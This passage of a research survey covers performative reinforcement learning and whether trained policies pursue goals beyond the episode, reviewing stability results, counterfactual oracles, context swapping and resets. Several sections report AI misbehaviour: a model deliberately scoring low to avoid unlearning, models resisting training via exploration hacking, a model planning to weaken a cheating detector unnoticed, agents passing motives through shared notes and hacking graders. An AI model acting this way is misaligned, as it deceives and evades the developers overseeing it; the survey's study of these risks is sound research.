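Retraining misses the optimal policy because it evaluates every candidate in the environment produced by the current policy. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, evaluate each candidate in its own environment. Their method changes the current policy slightly in a random direction, deploys the result, and measures its return after the environment has responded. It then repeats this in the opposite direction. The difference between the two returns shows whether moving in the first direction increases the return, including the effect of the environment's response. The method averages over many random directions to estimate which actions would increase the return, then moves the policy a small step towards those actions.

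At the news site's stable policy, this would mean making about 38% of headlines sensational in one trial and about 28% in another. Once readers have adjusted, the first earns 1.94 points and the second 2.04, so the site should print fewer sensational headlines. Ordinary retraining would not lead to this improvement, because both kinds of headline earn 2 points at the stable policy.

The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly and that every policy visits every state often enough. The method also adds a bonus for randomness, with strength λ, which must outweigh the environment's response. Chen and Huang call this condition regulariser dominance and show that, when it holds, any policy that small changes cannot improve is optimal. The method then comes within ε of the optimal policy after a number of policy evaluations that grows as ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε). Ignoring constants and the logarithm,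 an error of 0.1 takes 10,000 evaluations, or about 27 years at one evaluation a day.

The resulting policy is optimal only for the objective with the bonus. For the news site, the dominance condition requires a λ of at least 12. At that strength, the best policy prints sensational headlines 46% of the time and earns 1.82 points, less than the plain stable policy. A much weaker bonus would work here because the site's average has a single peak, but the theorem would not guarantee it. In Chen and Huang's simulation, their method earned more than repeated retraining, whether or not the bonus was counted.

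If the learner can model how the environment responds, it can use a method that needs fewer trial deployments. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) adds terms to the policy gradient for the policy's effects on rewards and transitions. One example is a bank whose lending decisions change the credit scores of later applicants. In simulations, the method earned more reward than two methods designed for stability. Despite the word "optimality" in the paper's full title, the method is guaranteed only to bring the policy within ε + 1/(1 − γ) of the optimum, up to constants. With γ = 0.9, the second term is 10, which is also the highest possible return if rewards are at most 1.

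### Stability without sensitivity conditions

Some environments respond abruptly. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall an example in which a program predicts a number between 0 and 1. If the prediction is above 1/2, the outcome is 0; otherwise it is 1. No prediction is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Such jumps occur when people act on a threshold, as when a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

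They let the learner choose at random among several models, and prove that if an algorithm has no regret, an equally weighted mixture of all the models it produces becomes stable, however the environment responds. In the example, a stable mixture splits its predictions equally between values just below 1/2 and just above it. The result is limited because it relies on ordinary regret. In the cooperation test, always defecting has no ordinary regret, but its policy regret is nearly as large as possible.

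*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, September 2026) found that the result does not fully carry over to reinforcement learning. The learner draws a policy from a mixture of policies before each episode, and the environment responds to that policy. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would earn more on average across the resulting environments. It is locally stable if no small change would help, judged on the states that the deployed policies visit.

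To show how local and global stability differ, Mandal constructs a chain of stages with two actions at each. One action is always safe, and the other sometimes ends the episode in failure. The safe action is the same at every stage, but it depends on the deployed policy and is whichever one makes that policy fail more often. Suppose there are ten stages and the unsafe action fails 20% of the time. No policy then survives more than 35% of the time, and the best ones choose almost at random. A policy that always takes the same action would survive every time in one environment and 11% of the time in the other, an average of 55% if the two are equally common. Small changes to the policy don't help, because they gain in one environment what they lose in the other. Only a coordinated change at every stage helps, so mixtures can be locally stable while none is globally stable.

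| Result | What it assumes about the environment's response | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining to one stable policy (2023) | Rewards and transitions respond smoothly, and the penalty is large enough | None for the penalised objective |
| Locally stable mixture (2026) | Nothing | Shrinks to zero |
| Globally stable mixture (2026) | Transitions stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed reference; rewards may respond in any way | At most γε_P/(1 − γ)³ |

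Both 2026 results use versions of Hedge, an algorithm that scales each action's probability by an exponential of its estimated value. For local stability, the algorithm also weights each state by how often the policy visits it. The gap then shrinks as 1/√T over T deployments. With ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the bound on the gap falls to 1, a tenth of the highest possible return, after about 69,000 deployments.

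For global stability, the transitions may change abruptly within the permitted range. But the guarantee is weak even when that range is narrow. If ε_P is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the remaining gap may be as large as 9 out of 10. Mandal calls a gap proportional to ε_P unavoidable, but the proof applies only to learners with a limited number of sampled episodes. For a learner with unlimited data, the chain example proves only that a smaller gap, proportional to ε_P², is unavoidable. The algorithms also need fresh episodes from each new environment, including some that start from states and actions the learner chooses. A team that retrains on the behaviour of real readers cannot arrange such starts. Mandal leaves gradually changing environments as an open problem.

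### When retraining stops changing the policy

When retraining no longer changes the policy, the training procedure has reached a fixed point, but the policy may still be poor. It may be the worst fixed policy available, as in the cooperation test, or the penalty may account for much of its behaviour. The environment may also still be changing. Keeping the policy in place for longer before retraining can show whether it is, as it would have on the news site after day 40.

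The practitioner can find out whether a similar policy would do better by deploying slightly different policies, waiting for the environment to respond to each, and comparing their returns. Retraining on data from the current policy cannot show this, however much data there is. Testing small changes can still miss a better policy that differs from the current one in many ways at once, such as one that takes the same action at every stage of Mandal's chain.

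If the aim is confinement, a fixed point can reveal a fault in the training. In the cooperation test, exact retraining on each round's own reward leads to a policy that always defects or, with Mandal and colleagues' penalty, cooperates less than half the time. If retraining instead settles on a policy that mostly cooperates, the procedure is probably crediting the policy for its effects on later rounds. The cause could be, for example, a value estimate that crosses the episode boundary or an outer loop that selects among learners.

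## Policies that act for later episodes without being trained to

A policy may act for the sake of later episodes even if nothing in the training procedure credits it for doing so. Training changes how the policy behaves in the episodes that occur, but different goals can produce the same behaviour in those episodes and different behaviour elsewhere. A designer who finds no incentive to influence later episodes in the algorithm, the critic or any outer loop therefore still doesn't know whether the policy will try to influence them when it can.

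### Several goals can fit the same training

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example in which researchers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both behaviors earned the reward during training, so the updates did not favor the intended one.

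Goals can likewise differ in how far ahead they reach. For example, Carlsmith's imagined gold-coin model is rewarded for the coins it collects in ten minutes, but its goal is to get coins over all time. Suppose the model could spend 5 coins on a machine that starts producing coins after the ten minutes are up. A model with the longer goal would buy it and lose 5 coins of reward, and the update would discourage the purchase. If no such machine appears in training, the updates don't depend on whether the model's goal covers ten minutes or all time.

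The longer goal might survive even if it reduces reward somewhat, because training often leaves in place policies that fall short of the maximum. Carlsmith calls this slack. The longer goal might even increase reward, for example if it is simpler to represent and so leaves the network more capacity for finding coins. He compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected for concern about the next trillion years, yet some people do care about them. The comparison shows that such goals are possible, but it is little evidence of how often training would produce them.

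### How goals could come to reach past the episode

Carlsmith describes three ways a model could acquire a long-range goal. It might acquire one before it understands that it is in training, perhaps because it doesn't know that other episodes exist. It might acquire one later for unrelated reasons, as when a model trained to do science becomes curious about the universe in general. Or gradient descent might extend a goal's time horizon because that raises reward. A model whose goal extends past training has a reason to score well now, so that developers don't change the goal.

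The argument for expecting such goals to form on their own is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may develop the goal of getting the problem solved, even if that happens after the five minutes are up. The argument against is that acting on this goal can reduce the model's reward. If the model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century, it gets no reward for solving the problem, and training discourages writing the letter.

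A model may also learn a time limit in the wrong units. An assistant trained to finish each task within 100 clicks could learn to care about what happens within 100 clicks, which might take several weeks in deployment. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes goals that outlast the episode more likely. But a model can lack such goals without having any concept of an episode. If it cares only that its answer is honest, it doesn't care about the answer's consequences, whenever they occur.

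Gradient descent would have more trouble selecting for a long-range goal, because it moves in small steps and each step has to raise reward. Extending a model's curiosity slightly further into the future doesn't give the model a reason to score well if developers could still change it within that time. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change to the man's synapses seems likely to make him care most about the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't rule out that gradient descent could create such a goal, though, since similar reasoning might suggest that eyes could not evolve.

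Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that such a goal would last. A model that seeks reward for the sake of a later goal needs extra reasoning to connect the two. If training never requires that reasoning, the model may lose it and just seek reward. The essay also suggests that the opposite could happen after training. A model that mostly wants reward now, but has some weak long-term goals, might come to favour the long-term ones when it reflects, because short-term goals are less likely to lead a model to preserve them. Both arguments are speculative, with no experiments to support them.

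A language model's training text may also matter. This text usually refers to an AI system by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, and developers often also train the model to have a consistent character. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* argues that a model that starts to seek reward may therefore count the reward of every copy as its own. On this account, the model starts out seeking reward beyond the episode, and training has to narrow its focus to reward within the episode. The essay adds that this narrowing could be easy, because both motives aim at reward and differ only in whose reward counts.

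### Whether gradient descent removes long-range planning

In the 2019 discussion where Ofer proposed his rule of replacing failed models, Wei Dai and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about whether gradient descent would leave long-range planning in place. Hubinger pointed out that reinforcement learning sets a discount between steps within an episode, but none between episodes. He thought that if the boundary between episodes is messy, as when an agent works in the real world and its actions in one episode can affect the next, the agent would naturally keep applying something like its usual discount past the boundary. Such agents might also be simpler, and so easier for training to find, than agents that ignore everything after an artificial cutoff.

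Wei Dai had considered this possibility and come to doubt it. He expected a network to have parameters that control how far ahead it plans. If planning past the end of an episode lowers that episode's return, a slightly shorter planning horizon raises it, so gradient descent should keep shortening the horizon until the agent is fully myopic.

They were partly talking about different systems. Wei Dai was mostly thinking of a program that answers questions and learns from correct answers, which has no sequence of steps to plan over. He asked why designers couldn't also set the discount factor to zero within the episode. That works if an episode is a single step. But if a task takes fifty steps and the reward comes at the end, a discount factor of zero gives no credit to the first forty-nine steps.

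Hubinger's argument also has a gap, because the discount factor is part of the algorithm that computes the updates, and the network doesn't have to contain anything like it. Redwood Research notes that language models usually receive one reward at the end of an episode, so they may have no gradual discounting to extend. They would be more likely to carry over a general sense of what they are working on, such as finishing a software project.

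How well Wei Dai's reply works depends on how often the sacrifice comes up in training and how much reward it gives up. The table gives rough estimates based on the single-parameter learner from the cooperation test. It shows how many episodes of average plain policy-gradient updates, at a learning rate of 0.1, would reduce a behaviour from 50% to 10% of the occasions when it is possible. These figures, and those for the part-sorting robot below, are original calculations.

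| Behaviour that helps later episodes | Cost to current return | How often it is possible | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation test** | 0.5 | Every episode | 270 |
| **Cheap** | 0.01 | Every episode | 13,000 |
| **Rare** | 0.5 | 1 episode in 1,000 | 270,000 |
| **Cheap and rare** | 0.01 | 1 episode in 1,000 | 13 million |
| **Free** | 0 | Any | Never |
| **Also useful now** | −0.01 | Every episode | Never; it rises to 90% in 13,000 |

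The reply is clearly right in the top row. When acting for later episodes doesn't reduce current reward, the average update doesn't push either way, so the agent's behaviour depends on what it happened to generalise from its other training. Hubinger's argument matters most in this case. Leaving a note often sacrifices little or no reward, and a clear note may also help the agent organise its current work. Redwood Research similarly argues that a model that cares mostly about current reward and only slightly about the long term can still be led by that slight concern to undermine its developers' later plans when doing so sacrifices almost no reward.

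The table treats each behaviour as if it had its own parameter. In a large network, situations share parameters, so a penalty in one situation can also suppress similar behaviour in others. Rare behaviours might therefore disappear much faster, or they could spread faster if training rewards similar behaviour.

Training may not make an agent fully myopic, even if the agent often gives up a lot of reward to benefit later episodes. Suppose the part-sorting robot plans ahead and gives the next episode's points a weight w, compared with 1 for points now. Gentle handling loses 1 point now and gains 4 in the next episode, so the robot is gentle if w is above 1/4. Training on each episode's own return lowers w. Once w is below 1/4, the robot is usually rough, so training has little gentle handling left to discourage and lowers w less. A robot with w at 0.2 would look myopic in every training episode,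 but it would still give up 1 point to gain 10 in the next episode if it later got the chance.

So training removes foresight to the extent that acting on it loses reward in the trades offered. A designer who wants a stronger result can include trades in which a small sacrifice brings a very large later gain. Carlsmith similarly suggests offering the gold-coin model fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and training it against accepting. He is more optimistic about doing this before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a long-range goal may decline the offer because it recognises that accepting would lead to training against that behaviour.

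### The objection to the incentivized episode

All of this assumes a definite line between what training incentivizes and what it doesn't. Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as the span beyond which training does not directly pressure the model to care about consequences. The commenter who called this concept confused denies that a definition can supply the line, replying that the only such limit we know by definition is the end of training.

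Rewards given within an episode can encourage concern about what happens after it. Developers could reward behaviour that suggests a model cares about next year. With good enough tools for reading a network's internal workings, they could even reward the patterns that make up such concern. Every update would respond only to events within the episode, yet the developers would be training for a goal beyond it. Because they designed the training to produce that goal, it seems to apply direct pressure towards it.

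The commenter thinks directness is the wrong thing to look at. Keeping a number x small also keeps x² small, whichever one you think you are controlling. Similarly, if high reward within the episode goes together with caring about later episodes, training favours both. He or she proposes calling the span the "incentivizing episode", since we know which events produce the updates but not everything the updates encourage.

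Carlsmith grants part of this in his text. He says that where a longer-term goal earns more reward, it is more natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards it. He still counts the goal as reaching beyond the episode, because the later consequences don't themselves cause any update. The commenter allows that the practical effect may be small if the correction only changes "this can't happen" to "this will be rare".

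Redwood Research, though not answering this objection, gives a definition that is easier to apply, in which an episode is the set of actions that share reward with the current action. If a model does some work and then gets a separate reward for checking it, the work and the checking are different episodes, even if they appear in one transcript. If several transcripts contribute to one reward, they belong to the same episode. Someone with access to the training code can usually find out which actions share a reward.

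This definition does not determine how a policy will behave. In the cooperation test, Q-learning sometimes cooperated although no two rounds shared a reward. The definition also leaves open which goals a model will acquire, which was the commenter's main point. A designer who knows which consequences can affect an update can still predict where training will correct a policy that sacrifices reward, but cannot infer that the policy acts only for those consequences.

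### What changes when episodes are linked

If episodes are fully separate, a policy with long-range goals can't do anything in one episode that changes another. It may behave exactly like a policy whose goals cover only the current episode, and training then wouldn't tend to remove its long-range goals. Links between episodes let the policy act on those goals, but they also allow training to penalise those actions. The overall effect of links is therefore uncertain.

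*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* gives examples of training in which the penalty would occur. In a method called confessions, a model finishes a task and then gets a separate reward for reporting honestly how it behaved. A model that cares about reward in later episodes might hide a successful trick so that developers don't block it, and would score worse on the confession. Several copies of a model might also work on one codebase, each with its own subtask and reward. A copy that spends time helping the others does worse on its own subtask.

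The essay concludes that training in isolated environments could fail to remove a model's tendency to seek reward in other episodes. This is a drawback for designers who want confinement, because separating episodes removes both the opportunity to influence other episodes and the training penalty for doing so. But that penalty can either change the model's goals or teach it to hold back while developers are still changing it. The essay expects near-future models to be bad at holding back, and links between episodes to become more common as developers train more agents to work together.

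Links also let a policy affect the data that later updates use, even if the policy has no plan to do so. Suppose 1 task in 100 lets an agent give up half a point to help later episodes, and the agent does so half the time. At the rate in the table, training would take about 27,000 episodes to reduce this to 10%. Now suppose a program picks the tasks and cuts back on those that agents often fail. The sacrifices lower the agent's scores on the tasks where it can make them, so the program assigns those tasks less often. If it assigns them a tenth as often, the behaviour is penalized a tenth as often, and the correction takes about 270,000 episodes.

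A policy that did plan ahead could use such a link deliberately. Reinforcement learning depends on the model to generate its own training data, and Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models they had specially trained to underperform could resist further reinforcement learning. Links between episodes extend a model's influence over its training data, because its actions in one episode can change the conditions in which it generates data in others.

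Goals might even spread between agents without any parameter update. If agents share a notes file, one agent can write down reasons to care about the group's later success, and the next agent reads them as part of its task. Redwood Research lists shared memory and shared context among the ways a change in motives could pass from one copy of a model to another. The agents could then work for the success of each other's episodes, as some did during the attack in July 2026, even if a designer found no fault in the parameters.

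### Experiments with language models

Published experiments have come closer to measuring whether language models pursue reward than whether they give it up for later effects. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, change what a model believes by training it further on invented documents. The documents describe what the model's graders and other authorities prefer, without showing how any model behaves. The researchers then check whether the model's behaviour shifts towards the graders' supposed preferences.

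According to Apollo Research, sensitivity to graders' preferences was 40% in one model and 24% in an earlier checkpoint. After the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading, its average shift in the graders' favour rose from 33% to 86%. These results suggest that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what earns reward, but they don't show how far ahead the models look.

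*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), by the same group, says that all the group's results fit a model that only wants to please the grader, but also fit one that pleases the grader now to achieve something later. It suggests distinguishing the two by changing what the model believes about the graders' power. A model with a later goal should try harder to please graders who can affect that goal than graders who can't. The paper lists this as an open problem, though the group suspects that current models mostly want to please the grader for its own sake.

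One of its attempts came closer to testing whether a model would sacrifice current performance for a later benefit. The researchers taught Kimi K2.5, a language model, that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too high on a test of them, to see whether it would deliberately score low to avoid this. It did sometimes score low on purpose, but its reasoning showed that it sometimes believed the unlearning had already happened and that it was no longer clever enough to do well. From a low score alone, the model would have seemed to be making the sacrifice.

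*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* cites one transcript as weak evidence for such policies. Developers asked a model to write instructions for a program that detects cheating on tasks. The model reasoned about how to weaken the detector without anyone noticing, even though nobody would use the detector on that episode. But researchers had built this model specifically to cheat, so the transcript is little evidence of what ordinary training produces.

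In a more direct test, which Redwood Research calls an honest test, developers give a model real control over its own reward in a sealed-off environment and tell it truthfully what they are doing. A model that cares only about the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if developers then decide not to release it, while a model that cares about being released should refuse to. But a model may not believe the offer, and training models to pass the test may only teach them to distrust it.

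It can also be hard to tell what a model believes about its situation. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that models reasoned more about the reward process after further capabilities training, even if they had already had safety training. In some test scenarios, this reasoning was so elaborate that OpenAI could not easily tell whether a model thought it was in training.

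An experiment on linked episodes could avoid some of these problems by making the model give up some reward to leave a note. The tester freezes the model's weights and deducts a few points if it leaves a useful note at the end of a task. In half the trials, chosen at random, she tells the model that the note will be available in the next episode, and in the other half that she will delete it. The deduction is the same in both, so current reward can't explain a difference in how often the model leaves a note. If the true rates were 10% and 5%, she would need about 430 trials of each kind to detect the difference with 80% power. A positive result would show that the model gives up reward for a later episode, but not whether it does so to increase later reward or just to help whoever comes next.

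## Choosing between separating episodes and joining them

When one episode can affect another, a designer who wants to confine the policy to a single episode can separate them, either by preventing the policy from affecting later episodes or by giving it no credit for doing so. If she wants high long-run reward instead, she can join the episodes so that training counts the later effects.

Separating episodes and joining them can each train unwanted behavior. If a worker separates the part-sorting robot's training episodes by tidying its tray before each one, the robot learns rough handling. If nobody tidies the tray after deployment, this robot settles at 7 points per episode, while a gentle robot would get 10. Joining the episodes would have taught it to be gentle, but joining also rewards every other effect on later episodes. A coding agent trained on joined episodes gains from any note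 that raises later scores, including one that explains how to fool the grader. The worked examples below are original calculations unless attributed to a named work.

### Resets and isolation

The most direct way to separate episodes is to make each one start from the same distribution, whatever happened before. For a coding agent, this means a fresh disk, its own copy of every service, its own credentials and no access to websites that other agents can write to. The reset has to run after every episode, whatever the agent did, and from outside the agent's reach, since an agent could edit a cleanup script stored in its own container. Parallel episodes need separate copies throughout, because they could otherwise affect each other before the reset runs.

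Isolation has drawbacks besides the computing power it uses. An agent that never trains on a live website doesn't learn to use one, and a person has to restore a robot's workbench. Isolation also removes the training penalty for sacrificing reward to help later episodes. The timing of resets matters too when many copies run in parallel. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, cites evidence that resetting all the copies at once harmfully shifts the training data, and that staggering the resets avoids this.

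If a full reset is impossible, the designer can let one episode affect the next but avoid crediting the earlier episode for reward earned in the later one. To do this, the designer scores each episode on its own return, treats its end as a termination, fixes the baseline before it begins, and tests checkpoints from a standard start. An outer loop such as population-based training (PBT) still needs a separate fix.

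### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. It lets learners change their environments but gives the benefits to other learners.

1. The designer starts N learners in N copies of the environment.
2. Each learner takes one action in its current copy and receives the reward.
3. Every learner moves on to the next copy in a fixed rotation. The copies stay as the learners left them.
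4. After T steps, the outer loop ranks the learners and replaces the worst, as usual.

If N is larger than T, no learner acts twice in the same copy between two rankings. Suppose one gentle robot and two rough ones rotate among three trays, each robot handling one tray per episode. Once the trays have settled into a pattern, the robots earn the following points per episode.

| | Each keeps its own tray | Robots swap trays |
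|---|---|---|
| **Gentle robot** | 10 | 6 |
| **Rough robot that follows it** | 7 | 11 |
| **Other rough robot** | 7 | 7 |

Without swapping, the outer loop copies the gentle robot, but with swapping it removes that robot, because the robot always gets a scattered tray and leaves a tidy one for a competitor. The downside of confinement here is that the population then becomes entirely rough and earns 7 points per episode.

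In both of the simple tests that Krueger and colleagues ran, context swapping reduced the undesired behaviour to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. It also worked with the two algorithms they used to isolate the mechanisms behind PBT's effect. The main exception was small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of 1, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

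The fixed rotation is one possible explanation. The same learner always follows a given learner into each environment. If PBT happens to replace a cooperator's follower with a copy of the cooperator, the copy gets the benefits of cooperating. A copy placed at random lands there 1 time in 9 with ten learners and 1 time in 999 with a thousand. Shuffling the order after each ranking would prevent such pairs from lasting. Chance also has a larger effect in a small population.

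Context swapping did not work well in the simulated news recommender, although its 20 learners outnumbered the 10 steps between rankings. Persistent effects may be part of the reason. In the cooperation test, an action affects only the next round, so its effect ends long before the learner returns. A recommender returns to the same readers after 20 steps, when the changes it made to their tastes may remain. When effects last, there must therefore be more learners than steps between rankings, and the rotation must also take longer than the effects take to fade.

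The method assumes that the copies of the environment do not affect each other. If agents in different copies use the same package server, an agent can leave a note there from one copy and read it from another, so its action in the first copy can benefit it in the second. A designer can copy a simulator or a container exactly, but not a real population of readers. Dividing the readers into twenty groups only approximates separate copies, because readers in different groups talk to each other and read the same news elsewhere.

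### Training on answers that nobody has read

Predictions pose a special problem because people react to them. If a trusted program forecasts that a company will fail, investors may leave and make the forecast come true. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design called the counterfactual oracle. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions, and each question is one episode.

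1. People ask the oracle for a quantity F, such as a company's stock price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random device then decides, with a small probability, to erase the answer.
3. If it does not erase the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and is switched off. People read the answer only after that.
4. If it does erase the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

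Let E be the event of an erasure and I_E a variable that is 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. With squared error as the measure of accuracy, the reward is

R = −I_E · (F − o)².

The oracle's answer affects its reward only if the answer is erased, so the best answer is the expected value of F given erasure, E[F | E]. Nobody reads an erased answer, so the answer cannot change this value. A self-fulfilling prediction therefore cannot increase the oracle's reward.

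Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies with a small neural network. A company earned its natural profit if nobody saw the prediction, and 70% of its natural profit plus 60% of the predicted profit if people saw it. For example, a company with a natural profit of 6 earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

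Ordinary retraining would have removed the second error, but by changing the profit as well as the prediction. After seeing a profit of 7.8, a program trained on the outcomes of published predictions would raise its next prediction, which would raise the profit again. This would continue until the prediction and the profit were both 10.5. A reader could learn little from that accurate forecast about how the company would have done without a published prediction. The counterfactual oracle keeps predicting 6, so a reader has to allow for the effect of publication.

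Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in machine-learning terms. The system learns from correct answers, called labels, which people or programs produce without any influence from its output. It keeps learning while in use, but only from randomly selected episodes. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why the selection must come after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict which episodes will count, training episodes cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so good behaviour in training should carry over to the other episodes.

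The oracle learns only from questions whose answers are erased, so this method loses both training data and usable answers. If the device erases 1% of answers, 100,000 questions yield only 1,000 training examples. Some questions also need costly action to resolve. For example, an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model world that the oracle uses for planning. This avoids discarding real answers, but the predictions then depend on how well the model describes a world in which nobody sees them.

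Even the original design does not fully separate the episodes. A forecast published on Monday can calm a market, which makes Tuesday's hidden question easier to answer. Ordinary updates on Tuesday's error do not reward Monday's forecast for this effect. An outer loop that kept the most accurate of several oracles could reward it, if each oracle influenced its own market.

### When several oracles learn from each other

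The design also fails if someone else publishes an answer to the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle after the first one's answer has been erased. The first might predict that this will happen, and so describe a world in which people have read the second answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe how this could happen by accident. Users whose answer was erased may rephrase the question and ask again. Two companies might also run separate oracles on the same subject, such as the price of semiconductors. Each oracle would then predict as if nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's.

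In the profit example, suppose two oracles forecast profits for the company that would naturally earn 6, and people respond to the average of the forecasts they see. Each oracle trains only on those of its answers that nobody read. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, people still see the second's answer, b, so the company earns 4.2 + 0.6b, and the first oracle learns to predict that amount. The second oracle learns from the first's answers in the same way. If each hides 1% of its answers independently, both settle at about 10.4, close to the self-confirming value of 10.5.

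Using one random draw to hide both answers solves this, as one commenter on Wei Dai's post implied. Both oracles then predict 6. A single company could arrange this for its own systems, and could also hold back rephrased versions of a question whose answer is hidden until that question resolves. Competing companies would have to cooperate to do the same.

### The grader as a remaining link

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in the comments on *Counterfactual Oracles*. Wei Dai's argument assumed that the oracle's output could affect its grade only by being accurate. But the grader is a physical system, and the output could in principle affect it. Turner argued that making the grader very hard to hack has the same weakness as locking a dangerous AI in a box, because in both cases people are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

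Wei Dai replied that the oracle's output could sit in a memory buffer until a very simple program measured its distance from the label. He asked whether this wasn't much safer than producing the labels after seeing the output. Christiano answered instead that gradient descent would not optimise for hacking the grader. The mathematics supports him, because the update uses the slope of (f − o)² with the recorded value f held fixed, so it contains no term for how the output o might change f or the program that computes the distance. An oracle that did hack the grader to get zero loss would stop receiving updates, but Christiano pointed out that the same is true of any other tampering with training.

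On this view, the danger lies in the goals a model might acquire, not in what the updates reward. Wei Dai first thought that solving that problem would fully address Turner's concern, but he changed his mind because a model that wants a small distance between its output and the label could still try to break out and change the label. A safe model would have to act as if it couldn't influence the label, even when it could. Wei Dai doubted that training could produce such an unnatural agent.

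Christiano's reply is enough for a forecasting program that cannot reach its grader and has no plans of its own. Turner's objection applies to a capable model that has already acquired goals that extend beyond the episode. Random erasure does nothing to stop such a model from acting on those goals.

### Longer episodes

The simplest way to join episodes is to treat K consecutive episodes as one. The objective is then the expected total return of all K, and ordinary algorithms give each action credit for its effects up to the end of the combined episode. The block method from online learning does something similar by repeating one action throughout a block.

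When K episodes are joined into one unit, each unit can still affect the next. A robot that can tell which episode of the unit it is in will be gentle in the first K − 1 episodes and rough in the last, when leaving the tray tidy no longer increases its return. The next unit therefore starts with a scattered tray. The robot averages 10 − 3/K points per original episode, which is 8.5 for K = 2 and 9.7 for K = 10.

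Longer units also make learning noisier. The algorithm weights an action in the first episode by the sum of K returns. If these vary independently, the sum has K times the variance of one return, so measuring the action's effect equally well takes about K times as many samples. A designer can use a carryover test to measure how many episodes the effects last, and avoid making K much larger than that.

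Language-model agents have a similar problem inside a single long task, where one reward at the end may follow hundreds of decisions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines giving every decision the same credit, which is coarse, with comparing individual steps, which is more precise but noisier. The mix varies by decision, depending on how improbable the model's response was. This method had the highest average success rate of those compared in two simulated environments. Better credit assignment can make long units more practical, but it only assigns credit for rewards inside the unit.

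### Average reward without a final episode

A continuing formulation removes the last episode altogether. The objective is the average reward over an endless run,

g(π) = lim (1/T) · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] as T → ∞.

A sum of rewards over an endless run would usually be infinite, so the critic learns a relative value h(s), which measures how much more total reward follows from state s than from a typical state. The residual becomes

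δ = r − g + h(s′) − h(s).

For a robot that is normally gentle, g is 10. The robot loses 4 points once if the tray is scattered, so h is 4 higher for a tidy tray. Starting from a tidy tray, gentle handling gives a residual of 10 − 10 + 0 = 0, and rough handling gives 11 − 10 − 4 = −3. Training therefore reinforces gentle handling in every episode, without anyone having to choose a discount factor.

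The difficulty is now in learning h. If an action's effects last for a thousand episodes, the critic has to detect a small difference in the sum of a thousand noisy returns. The objective is also unaffected by any loss that eventually ends, so breaking a hundred grippers before learning to be careful does not lower the average over an infinite run. The formulation suits systems that can always recover. If one accident can ruin the equipment permanently, the average depends on whether the accident has happened, so a single number g no longer describes every state.

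### Learning with few resets

Robots in homes and factories work without anyone resetting the scene, so they are the natural case for joined episodes. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when large pretrained robot models learn with joined episodes. In its simulation, a robot has 80 steps for each task of putting objects on receptacles. Four tasks share each scene, so a plate that the robot knocks aside in one task stays there for the next.

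| Scene reset | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|
| **After every task** | 65% | 65% |
| **After every 4 tasks** | 37% | 25% |
| **After every 32 tasks** | 0% | 2% |

The table gives the success rates of two models after training. Between resets, objects drifted apart until some were beyond the robot's reach. No action could then earn a reward, so the training data provided no learning signal for the updates.

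Some resets helped much more than others. Moving only the arm back to its starting pose, which needs no person, raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 points when the scene was reset every 4 tasks and by 10 points when it was reset every 32. With arm resets and a scene reset every 32 tasks, the success rate was 14%. Resetting the scene more often at the start of training raised the rate to 40%. Resetting the scene whenever an object had left the robot's reach raised the rate to 64%, and this rule also did best when every method had the same budget of 1,000 resets. Training the robot to reset the scene itself did not help, because the extra tasks were as hard to learn as the original ones.

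Learning a reset can cause another difficulty. *ReBound* (2026), which trains a real vehicle in agile driving, notes that if the driving and reset policies learned together, the driving policy would face reset times that kept changing.

Wu and colleagues also found that models trained with a reset every 4 tasks coped better than conventionally trained ones with unfamiliar layouts and sequences of tasks. They attribute the improvement on unfamiliar layouts to practice in disordered scenes. However, learning to work in a mess doesn't necessarily teach a robot to avoid making one. Training rewards the robot for leaving good conditions for the next task only if credit crosses from one task to the next.

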